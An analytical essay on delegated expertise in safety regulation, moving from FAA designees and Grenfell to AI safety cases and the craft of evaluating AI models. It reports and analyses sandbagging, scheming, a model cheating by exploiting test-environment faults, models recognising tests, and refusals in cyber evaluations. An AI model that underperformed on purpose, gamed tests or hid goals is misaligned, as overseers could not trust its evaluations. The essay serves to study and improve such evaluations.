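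Commercial pressure is another, less sociological explanation for the MAX. Boeing had sold the aircraft to Southwest Airlines on the promise that pilots would not need extra training, and Dostert puts the penalty for breaking it at $280 million. The House committee's staff found that senior FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's specialists in ways that suited Boeing, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In that case the FAA had the expertise but its managers chose not to act on it, so better ways of choosing designees would not have helped.

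### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the people a company selects to act on the agency's behalf. This restores part of the authority the FAA gave up in 2005. Those people may contact the FAA directly, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with their work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about a new critical feature.

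Congress can give FAA engineers the power to reject a candidate, but the engineers still need the experience to know when to use it. Doing more of the work itself doesn't guarantee the FAA an independent view either. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the work to return the MAX to service, when both organisations knew they were being watched.

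In August 2026 the FAA approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots receive warnings. This is a change from how it treated MCAS, though the agency is describing its own work. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one that the FAA update its rule on how far a new version of an old design must meet current standards.

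The FAA has also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual finished aircraft is safe to operate. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported in July that after eight months the two had made comparable findings about production quality, so it let Boeing resume the work for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

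Regulators rarely get to check the people they rely on this directly, with both groups doing the same job on similar aircraft. The result has limits, since Boeing's staff presumably knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the two groups. It also concerns manufacturing, where the same questions come up on every aircraft. The FAA can't alternate weeks on a decision like how far MCAS may move the tail, because it comes up only once in a design.

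### Fire engineers in Britain

Since 1985, English building regulations have mostly stated goals rather than detailed rules. One requires a building's external walls to resist the spread of fire "adequately". Deciding what is adequate takes judgement, as does deciding which point on a fan blade is most vulnerable. Designers can follow official guidance, which describes standard ways to comply, or use calculations and tests to argue that an unusual building is safe enough. A council official or private inspector then has to decide whether to accept the argument.

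Graham Spinardi, who had studied weapons designers with MacKenzie, analysed this arrangement in a 2019 article, "Performance-based design, expertise asymmetry, and professionalism". The specialist who designs a building's fire protection usually knows more about fire engineering than the people who approve it. Approvers may be unable to tell a sound calculation from one that rests on convenient assumptions, so they have to trust the designer. The FAA has the same difficulty, but it had a procedure for deciding whom to trust. In England, by contrast, the developer hired the fire engineer and could often choose the inspector too, and anybody could use the title "fire engineer".

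In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the outside through combustible cladding from a recent refurbishment, and 72 people died. The public inquiry's final report, in September 2024, found incompetence among most of the firms involved. The fire engineering consultancy, Exova, had written that the refurbishment would have "no adverse effect" on the spread of fire outside the building, and that a later version of its report would confirm this with an analysis. Exova never produced that version, and nobody on the project made sure it did. The inquiry held that both Exova and the council's building control department bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition.

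Unequal expertise explains only part of this. An official doesn't need training in fire engineering to notice that a promised analysis is missing, although an official who expects to defer to the specialist may be less likely to ask for it. The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" by companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, so even a skilled reviewer would have been working from misleading evidence.

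The inquiry recommended that the law should protect the title of fire engineer and that an independent body should regulate the profession. It also wanted a group of practising and academic engineers to set out what a competent fire engineer should know and be able to do. The government accepted these recommendations in February 2025 and convened a panel of experts that year. The inquiry also raised the question of whether people with a commercial interest in the outcome should approve buildings at all, which applies equally to designees.

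### What licences and reputations convey

A written statement of competence will help universities design courses and clients know what to ask for. Like Polanyi's list of symptoms, however, it won't teach anyone to judge a real case. Licensing can add a test of this judgement if it requires supervised practice. An experienced engineer then sees how the candidate handles a doubtful test result, and assessors can ask why the candidate accepted one piece of evidence and rejected another. An examination alone would mostly test explicit knowledge.

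A licence also gives engineers a strong reason to refuse a client's request that could get them struck off, and an excuse the client will understand. It makes engineers more likely to use the judgement they have, though it doesn't improve that judgement. It would be weaker protection for people in the position of Boeing's representatives, whose employer also controlled their careers.

An engineer's reputation among peers is more detailed than a licence, which a person either has or lacks. Colleagues know who is excellent on structures but careless about software, and who will admit a mistake. An engineer told Downer that some people understand the technology but can't be trusted "to do the right thing for the right reason", and that knowing where to draw the line is an entirely social question.

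Reputations are hard for outsiders to judge. A newcomer, a foreign regulator or an outside auditor of an AI company may not hear what colleagues say about someone, or may not know whom to believe. Colleagues can also think well of somebody for being easy to work with, which does not show that the person would be a good inspector. In a young field, few people have had their judgement tested by events, so a good reputation may mean only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

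The older designee system combined the strengths of both, with a period of observed practice, authority that varied with the person, and continuing contact afterwards. But it needed FAA engineers who were good enough to recognise a good engineer. The National Academies suggested in 1980 that FAA staff might spend a year or more working at NASA, a manufacturer, a research laboratory or a university to keep their knowledge current. A regulator could also test its judgement of designees directly. Its staff would write down which designees they trusted most and least, have independent engineers fully redo a sample of each designee's work, and check whether the least trusted designees had made the most errors.

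## What changed when safety cases moved from engineering to AI

Since 2024, AI safety researchers have been adapting the safety case, the structured argument that engineers write for aircraft and reactors. They seem to have learned the method mostly from papers and official guidance, with little help at first from experienced practitioners. Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argue that AI researchers lost important parts of the method. They are right about some of these losses, but AI researchers made other changes on purpose, and safety engineers also disagree about a few of the disputed points.

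### How the method reached AI

The proposal that later work built on came out in March 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, noted that six British industries already used safety cases, and sorted the possible arguments for AI into four kinds. They compared these to reasons for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond:

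- Inability: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. (The robber is a baby.)
- Control: the system could do so if it were free, but restrictions prevent it. (The robber is in jail.)
- Trustworthiness: the system could do so, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend. (The robber is committed to obeying the law.)
- Deference: AI advisers with a record of good judgement consider the system safe. (The manager of a security firm vouches for the diamond.)

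Government researchers took up the idea within months. In August 2024, Geoffrey Irving's *Safety cases at AISI* announced that the UK institute would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) then explored how the method might work for the most capable models. In November, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gave a detailed outline for arguing that a model could not add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Researchers at the institute and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote the template.

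AI companies describe in their safety frameworks which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks, which Feakins and colleagues trace to the early papers. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues presented safety cases as a way for companies to keep the commitments in their frameworks.

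Assurance specialists had a smaller part at this stage. Goemans and colleagues based their template partly on earlier ones for self-driving vehicles, and they thanked Robin Bloomfield, who had worked on those, for his comments. This contact was useful because Bloomfield has spent years developing methods for safety cases, but it was much more limited than writing a safety case together.

### From a failed test to a missing ability

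Suppose a company wants to show that its model cannot help an amateur find security flaws in the software that runs a power grid. It gives the model exercises that require breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden piece of text. The model does badly, and the company concludes that it lacks the ability.

That "so" covers several assumptions. The table sets them out, drawing mainly on Goemans and colleagues. The last row comes from Clymer and colleagues.

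| What has to be true | What could defeat it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The exercises need the same skills as a real attack | Testers under commercial pressure chose tasks that the model does badly | Outside experts check the choice of tasks |
| The pass mark shows when the model's help becomes dangerous | Volunteers who set the benchmark were less motivated than real attackers | Experiments with people at several levels of skill |
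| The test covers the ways people would use the model | A skilled user builds it into an agent with extra tools | Test it both as an agent and as an assistant to a person |
| Testers brought out everything the model can do (elicitation) | Attackers have better tools or private training data | Train the model further on the task, and set a cautious pass mark |
| The model was trying | It deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging | Train it on correct solutions, though this may not reveal every ability |
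| The model will not become more able while in use | New tools or further training improve it | Keep a wide margin below the danger level, and keep testing |

The company's conclusion is much more modest once its assumptions are stated. On tasks that outside experts thought realistic, the model scored well below the danger level even after a thorough effort to raise its score, and testers found no sign that it was deliberately underperforming. The model therefore probably lacks the ability now, and the company will test it again when better tools appear.

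A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with that ability would be unlikely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability fails 95% of the time, and that the company initially thinks its model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. If poor testing would make even a capable model fail half the time, a failure raises the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to only about 66%. If a capable model would fail just 5% of the time, the same result raises it to 95%. The reported score is the same in both cases, so the reader also needs to know how good the testing was.

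Doubts also add up across an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied a seven-part fragment of the cyber template in which every part had to hold. If the parts are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each one. To reach 95% overall, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 90% confidence in each, the total would fall below 50%. Several separate arguments for the same claim might raise confidence, but the paper leaves open whether anybody could reach the level that catastrophic risks require.

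The template makes these assumptions much easier to discuss, and a newcomer can learn the list in an afternoon. It is less helpful for deciding which row to worry about for a particular model. An experienced tester might accept five rows quickly and spend a month on the sixth, and a safety case that treats all six alike would hide that judgement.

### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticised

The York appraisal makes four main criticisms that bear on how the method travelled.

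AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues argue that no other safety-critical industry would let a developer call a system safe by testing the finished product and ignoring how it was made. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and testing is one check among many. For an AI model, such decisions might include leaving information about weapons out of the training data or rejecting a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

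Clymer and colleagues deliberately adapted safety cases to "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and said that others could extend their framework to training, which Irving's definition had included. They also wanted auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if it no longer held. But the narrower scope gives up an important advantage of starting early, when a team can still change the design. A team that starts with a finished model comes close to writing what Kelly called an "apologetic" safety case.

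The appraisal's complaint about missing arguments concerns one claim in the cyber template, that the AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Goemans and colleagues attached three pieces of evidence directly to this claim, with no connecting argument: the developer monitors for new attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Attaching evidence directly is normal for a narrow claim, such as "supervisors checked the logbooks". But the cyberattack claim is very broad, and the evidence supports a different one, that the developer would notice an attack and respond in time.

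This looks like a small case of lost knowledge. The template's introduction explains that arguments show how evidence supports a claim, and most of its other branches contain arguments. The template even lists the obvious objections, that harm could come faster than any response and that a company would be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model. But this branch has no argument, and an experienced reviewer would probably have caught the omission.

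Researchers still disagree about whether to turn safety cases into fixed standards. Clymer and colleagues recommended fixed standards where possible, because they are more objective and make companies easier to hold to account. One example was Anthropic's rule that it must take specific measures to secure any model that can survive and copy itself on the internet. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to give engineers flexibility and have to change with the system. But they also call for industry standards on particular AI hazards, similar to those for cars. Aviation regulators rely heavily on detailed rules, and Habli himself had earlier asked researchers to compare safety cases with such rules. Clymer and colleagues wanted each standard to keep an explicit link to the argument behind it, so that people could see when the standard had gone out of date. This would meet part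 of the objection.

The dispute over risk cases involves both lost knowledge and deliberate adaptation. Citing Leveson and Haddon-Cave, Clymer and colleagues recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that an AI system is dangerous, so that regulators could put the system "on trial". Feakins and colleagues point out that safety authorities, including the MOD, had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave had meant them to replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues described his proposal correctly but did not mention its rejection. Anyone who knows the Nimrod inquiry only from its report could easily miss that history.

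The missing history matters less than the appraisal suggests, because Haddon-Cave wanted to rename and refocus the existing document, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted a second document written by people with no stake in the first. The ministry's decision is therefore little evidence of whether a second document would work. Assurance specialists themselves recommend something similar, which they call a counter-case.

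Feakins and colleagues also show how a misunderstanding can spread. A 2025 paper on AI testing took the MOD's standards to mean that developers need only confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". In practice the ministry expects safety work to continue until equipment leaves service. Feakins and colleagues suspect that the mistake came from learning about safety cases through the AI literature. They also list 13 examples of AI safety cases and related company policies, none of which had gone through formal peer review. Review by an engineering journal would have given an experienced engineer one chance to correct such mistakes before other people copied them.

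### What AI researchers had good reason to change

Engineers usually start with written requirements for what each part of a system must do, and check the finished part against them. AI developers instead train a model on data, and nobody writes a full description of how it should behave. In his May 2026 talk *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, Stroud, of Adelard, a consultancy that helped develop safety case methods, listed this among the main problems of assuring AI. He also questioned whether independent checks on a trained system can go beyond testing it from outside. Because the behaviour was learned from data, an AI company may have no design reasoning to give an engineer who asks for it.

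Records of past failures are also scarce for the worst AI harms. Downer found that aviation regulators learn from large fleets of similar aircraft. AI products have many users, so everyday faults show up quickly, but widespread use provides little direct evidence about rare catastrophes. Goemans and colleagues could list conventional cyberattacks from experience but not the new kinds that AI might make possible. They refused to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk because nobody could reliably measure whether a model met it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of engineering's quantitative methods will be hard to apply to AI.

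AI researchers have acknowledged these gaps. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists open problems, including what the main claim of an AI safety case should be and how far current training encourages deception. Goemans and colleagues thought the hardest problem might be knowing when a list of risks is complete.

Some researchers also use safety cases to plan research, a purpose that engineers did not have in mind. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes how a team at the UK institute breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that people can work on at the same time. This is sensible even if no complete safety case comes out of it. The York researchers worry about splitting a safety case into pieces because stages of development affect one another. That worry becomes serious when somebody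 puts the pieces back together to justify a release.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will fail once models become capable enough, after which developers will have to argue that a model could do harm but won't. Engineering offers less guidance on that kind of argument, because components such as valves have no intentions to assess.

The York group thinks safety cases can be made for AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's approach, which covers both narrow and general-purpose AI and considers the social setting as well as the technology. The 2026 appraisal includes a sample argument about deception and weapons knowledge, divided into development, deployment and what happens afterwards. The sample is only an outline, so it doesn't yet show that an engineer's version of a safety case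 would work better on a real model.

### What specialists found in a published AI safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation, such as what oversight it was under. Tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

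*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett and working with Bloomfield, examined the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but they could not find a definition of "severe harm", a description of which Google staff would use the model, or any indication of whether the company had relied on the safety case when it released Gemini.

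The reviewers judged the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. Goemans and colleagues had called sandbagging hypothetical in 2024, but the reviewers counted DeepMind's failure to rule it out as a significant gap.

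The reviewers also looked for real events that contradicted the theory. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers, and to a 2012 trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is weaker because the reviewers had set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. Both were accidents, so they show that one bad change can slip past ordinary checks, but not how often somebody could do this on purpose.

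The review passed on assurance judgement better than most of the earlier contact had. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case. They read the argument separately, compared their doubts, and criticised one another's work alongside an expert. They had much less contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and received a draft for comment near the end. The reviewers learned a lot about examining an AI safety case, but they and the model's developers had little chance to build the transactional knowledge that comes from working on a project together.

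Several of the same people have since questioned what a finished safety case shows. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. They think haste and AI-written documents have made it weaker evidence of that. They propose checking whether the person who decides on a release can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say which parts they do not understand. They designed such tests for an imaginary robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

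### Does writing a safety case distort judgement?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that AI companies should focus on publishing risk reports rather than safety cases. He thinks that asking researchers to write a safety case puts them in the position of defending a model, and that this has "bad epistemic effects", meaning that they will reason less well about the danger. He expects the problem to be worse in AI because a company that could not make a good case would very likely carry on anyway. The researchers would then be under pressure to make the company look good, whatever they had found.

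He prefers a risk report, which collects the strongest evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and cases where there is too little evidence to rule a danger out. Independent experts would review the report and check that the company had not removed important facts from the published version.

Greenblatt also gives the best objection to his proposal, which is that developers should have to show that a model is safe, and a risk report might free them from doing so. When there is little evidence and the company controls most of it, "nobody has strong evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue, while "the company cannot show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would move anyone to act. He would include a safety case in the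 risk report for others to criticise, but not as the main document.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that changing the name would make authors more willing to write about extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticizing the AI version of the method. In engineering, they say, a safety case should gather evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he wants. This fairly describes good practice, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had the same instructions and still wrote what everyone already believed.

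Writing a safety case can also prompt ideas. One supporter quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* was trying to work out a complete safety argument for a future model. This led them to consider something they would not otherwise have been thinking about, using several different AI models whose hidden faults were unlikely to coincide. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the suggestion by Habli and colleagues that safety cases help mainly by making the people who write them understand the system.

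An experiment could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could give several teams the same test results, with known problems hidden in them. Half the teams would write a safety case and half a risk report, and the researchers would count how many of the problems each team reported. Until somebody tries this, Greenblatt's objection is strongest where the writers' employer has already decided to release the model.

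### A second method from safety engineering

AI researchers have also borrowed a method from Leveson, one of the main critics of safety cases. Her System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, what orders they can give, and what information they get back. They then ask how each order could lead to harm, for example if the controller doesn't give it when needed, gives it wrongly, or gives it too late. Finally, they look for reasons this might happen.

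The emergency plan in the cyber template, for example, relies on managers ordering the model to be taken offline. They might never give the order because the people monitoring attacks do not recognise a new kind. They might give it too late because the warning passes through several departments, or hesitate because withdrawal would cost a lot of money. If the company has let people download the model, the order will not affect their copies. Each problem suggests a specific requirement, such as giving one named person the authority to withdraw the model without asking the sales team. This kind of analysis would also have supplied much of the argument missing from the template's claim about new attacks.

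*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that AI companies need a more systematic way of finding hazards, and tries STPA on one threat. It also suggests that STPA's diagrams could help different groups talk to each other and prepare for incidents. The trial was an illustration and doesn't show whether STPA would find dangers that a company's own staff miss. The paper calls for more work on costs and benefits before companies decide whether to adopt the method.

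STPA may lose less than safety cases do when people learn it from a book, because it gives them questions to ask before they have a conclusion to defend. But they still have to decide what to include in the system, and a team that leaves the company's managers out of the diagram will not find the problems those managers cause. Goemans and colleagues suggest using STPA to support the claim that a safety case covers all the main risks.

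### How much contact the two fields have

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety researchers and safety engineers write papers together or cite each other. The closest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), compares AI safety with AI ethics instead. It maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the data. It uses co-authorship rather than citations because a citation is a poor sign of how far one researcher has engaged with another's work.

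The history of risk cases supports that choice. Clymer and colleagues cited both Leveson and Haddon-Cave but did not report how the MOD had responded. A citation count would still have recorded two links to safety engineering. Bloomfield was thanked in 2024 and was writing papers with AI researchers in 2026, which is better evidence of contact, but it concerns only one person.

Much of the joint work also comes from a single programme, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, which produced the 2025 study of confidence, the DeepMind review and the 2026 paper on understanding. Simon Mylius, the corresponding author of the STPA paper, worked on the confidence study. If the programme closed, its papers would still be available, but the two fields would lose one of the few places where their members have worked through a safety case together.

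## The unwritten skills of testing AI models

A safety case for an AI model often depends on the model failing a test, and someone has to decide what the failure means. Published protocols now cover much of testing, such as how to divide up the questions and which settings to record, but they give less help with noticing that a low score looks wrong or deciding when to stop trying to raise it.

Outsiders rarely see testers exercise this judgement. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 people who do red teaming (probing a model for harmful behaviour), partly because confidentiality left few chances to watch them work. Most of the evidence therefore comes from testers' own accounts. One of the most detailed is *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, in which staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe testing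 nine models for skill at cyberattacks. Two developers, whom the institute calls A and B, had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025.

### Choosing the tasks

The institute used 71 security puzzles, from novice to expert level, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. Each model tried each puzzle ten times, for a total of 6,390 attempts. The newest models solved 55% of the puzzles at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

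Much of the advice on choosing tasks is already in writing. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to state in advance what they want to measure, explain how the tasks relate to real use, and read some of the questions themselves. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote the guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers existing tests with automatic scoring, but not how to build a test or interpret the results.

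The choice of task also limits what a tester can find. METR (2024) warned that its protocol would miss some serious risks, such as a model helping someone engineer a pandemic.

Even a well-known test can contain tasks that almost no model could pass. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent. They started with tasks that nearly every model failed and tasks on which better models did relatively worse. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks had contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Without those 25, the average share of tasks that models passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

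The two averages imply that models had passed fewer than 2% of the removed tasks, so dropping them would roughly double the score. The result therefore depends on the team's judgement that the tasks were faulty. That judgement has some independent support, because Kirgis and colleagues discovered after finishing that another team had already published many of the same faults. The two teams had done much of the same work without knowing it. Kirgis and colleagues want a public register of each benchmark's known problems, which testers now report in scattered papers and posts.

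### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a puzzle when it can only answer in words may solve it when it can run code and try again. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. The institute gave its models five tools, including a command line, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) for each attempt.

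The written rules are clearest about how testers can avoid fooling themselves. The International Network suggests exploring ideas on two to five questions, tuning prompts and settings on roughly 70 to 80% of the questions, and keeping 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. Testers who tune on the questions used for the final score will overstate what the model can do. Testers should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. This record is close to the second-order measure of skill that Collins proposed for physics, because readers can see how much effort went into the final score.

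UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its checklist covers baselines, pilot studies and common faults. For the more intuitive parts of the work, the institute relies on a working group and on norms it expects to change. Its researchers also tell one another which techniques failed, to avoid repeating them.

No protocol settles when testers should stop trying to improve a model's performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that performance can always be improved in some way, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. METR (2024) offered a practical rule in its elicitation guidelines, though it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Testers may stop once they have removed every trivial fault on a set of practice tasks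 and dealt with either all the major causes of failure or the top five. They then declare that they don't expect another team to do much better. A tester who has worked with few other models would have little basis for that declaration.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. Many transcripts in the institute's cyber test contained more than 10,000 words. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten puzzles, then measured the length and make-up of all transcripts, and finally searched some of them for particular problems.

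About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, which it usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. These attempts looked like ordinary failures in the pass rate. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve puzzles it had not attempted. Other models worked for a while and then gave up, including one that began a long resignation message with "My dearest friend". Staff also found that two models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

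Testers have since written down more of what they look for. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who included staff from UK AISI, its American counterpart and METR, found that much of the existing knowledge about log analysis was in blog posts and internal reports. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* recommends reading attempts that barely passed or failed, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In the paper's worked example, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed some clear refusals because the models had worded them differently.

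A newcomer could use these tips immediately, but they do not replace a sense of how a capable model normally behaves. The institute admitted that its manual reading needed a stricter procedure, including a definition of what counts as an "issue". Experienced readers presumably notice more than beginners, but neither team compared the two groups.

### Inability or a poor setup?

When a model fails, testers have to decide whether to blame the model. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

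- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are B4's refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions. Testers should fix the problem, or count the attempt as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to reduce them on practice tasks, and let any that remain count against the model.
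- Trade-offs have an easy fix on one task that could cause trouble on another. For example, a model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Testers can either treat these as spurious, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on practice tasks and accept the rest.

Evaluators can disagree about how to apply the categories. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, but abandoning an approach too easily as a trade-off. A model that stops halfway through a puzzle could fit either description, and the choice of category affects its score.

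The clearest recent measurements of how much setup matters come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. The benchmark does not test for dangerous abilities, but people who do test for them face the same problem of interpreting a low score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score puzzled staff because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

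They read some of its attempts and traced much of the confusion to the harness, the program that controls what a model sees and remembers. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had already studied 160 attempts by two other models that scored below 1% in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI credits that analysis with inspiring its own. Both organisations saw models struggling, but OpenAI's staff had trained their model to build on its earlier reasoning, so they had a reason to suspect the harness. OpenAI also stood to gain from a higher score.

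A company testing for a dangerous ability has the opposite incentive. A low score is good news, so staff are less likely to look for a fault in the setup.

### What a gap between two scores means

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

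Part of this gap comes from a real difference in test conditions. ARC Prize described the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested an earlier version. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, so playing well includes deciding what to write down. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. This is like giving one student their full working from earlier questions and another only a page of notes. A higher score on the adapted setup therefore does not show that the model had a hidden skill on the standard one.

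The effort setting also mattered much more on the standard setup than on the adapted one. When ARC Prize varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned, the model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted setup. A tester who chose a low effort setting on the standard setup would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better memory.

ARC Prize told The Decoder that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). But the adapted score is usually more relevant for estimating danger, because OpenAI offers the same memory features to outside developers and a malicious user could switch them on. Knowing that these features matter is part of a tester's skill, but the 29.7-point gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much ability an unskilled tester would miss.

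Testers find large differences on other benchmarks too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases from coding tests, where papers often present improvements of 2 to 4 points as meaningful. The table shows how changes to the setup or the test affected scores.

| Model and test | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | A standard harness gave way to Anthropic's own | 45.9% | 55.4% |
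| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | The harness kept private reasoning and summarised old moves | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, ARC-AGI-3 | The same kind of change | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | A setup adapted for OpenAI's models | 70.3% | 100% |
| 13 models, airline customer service | Researchers removed faulty tasks | 20.8% | 40.0% |

Only some of these increases come from better elicitation. The airline models performed no better after the correction, because the researchers had changed only which tasks counted.

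### Cheating and test recognition

A score can also be too high. The institute checked for signs of lucky guesses or broken grading by looking for puzzles its models had solved in fewer than two messages, and found none, but deliberate shortcuts are harder to deal with.

METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

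Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Some people argue that finding a shortcut is itself a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test should help predict what the model will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may work only in the test. The choice is especially hard in cybersecurity tests, because finding an unexpected way into a system is close to the skill testers want to measure.

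A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Testers can overlook clues that reveal the test. In one benchmark of harmful requests, error messages contained a folder name that identified the test, and researchers noticed only later. The International Network advises testers to report any case where a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it.

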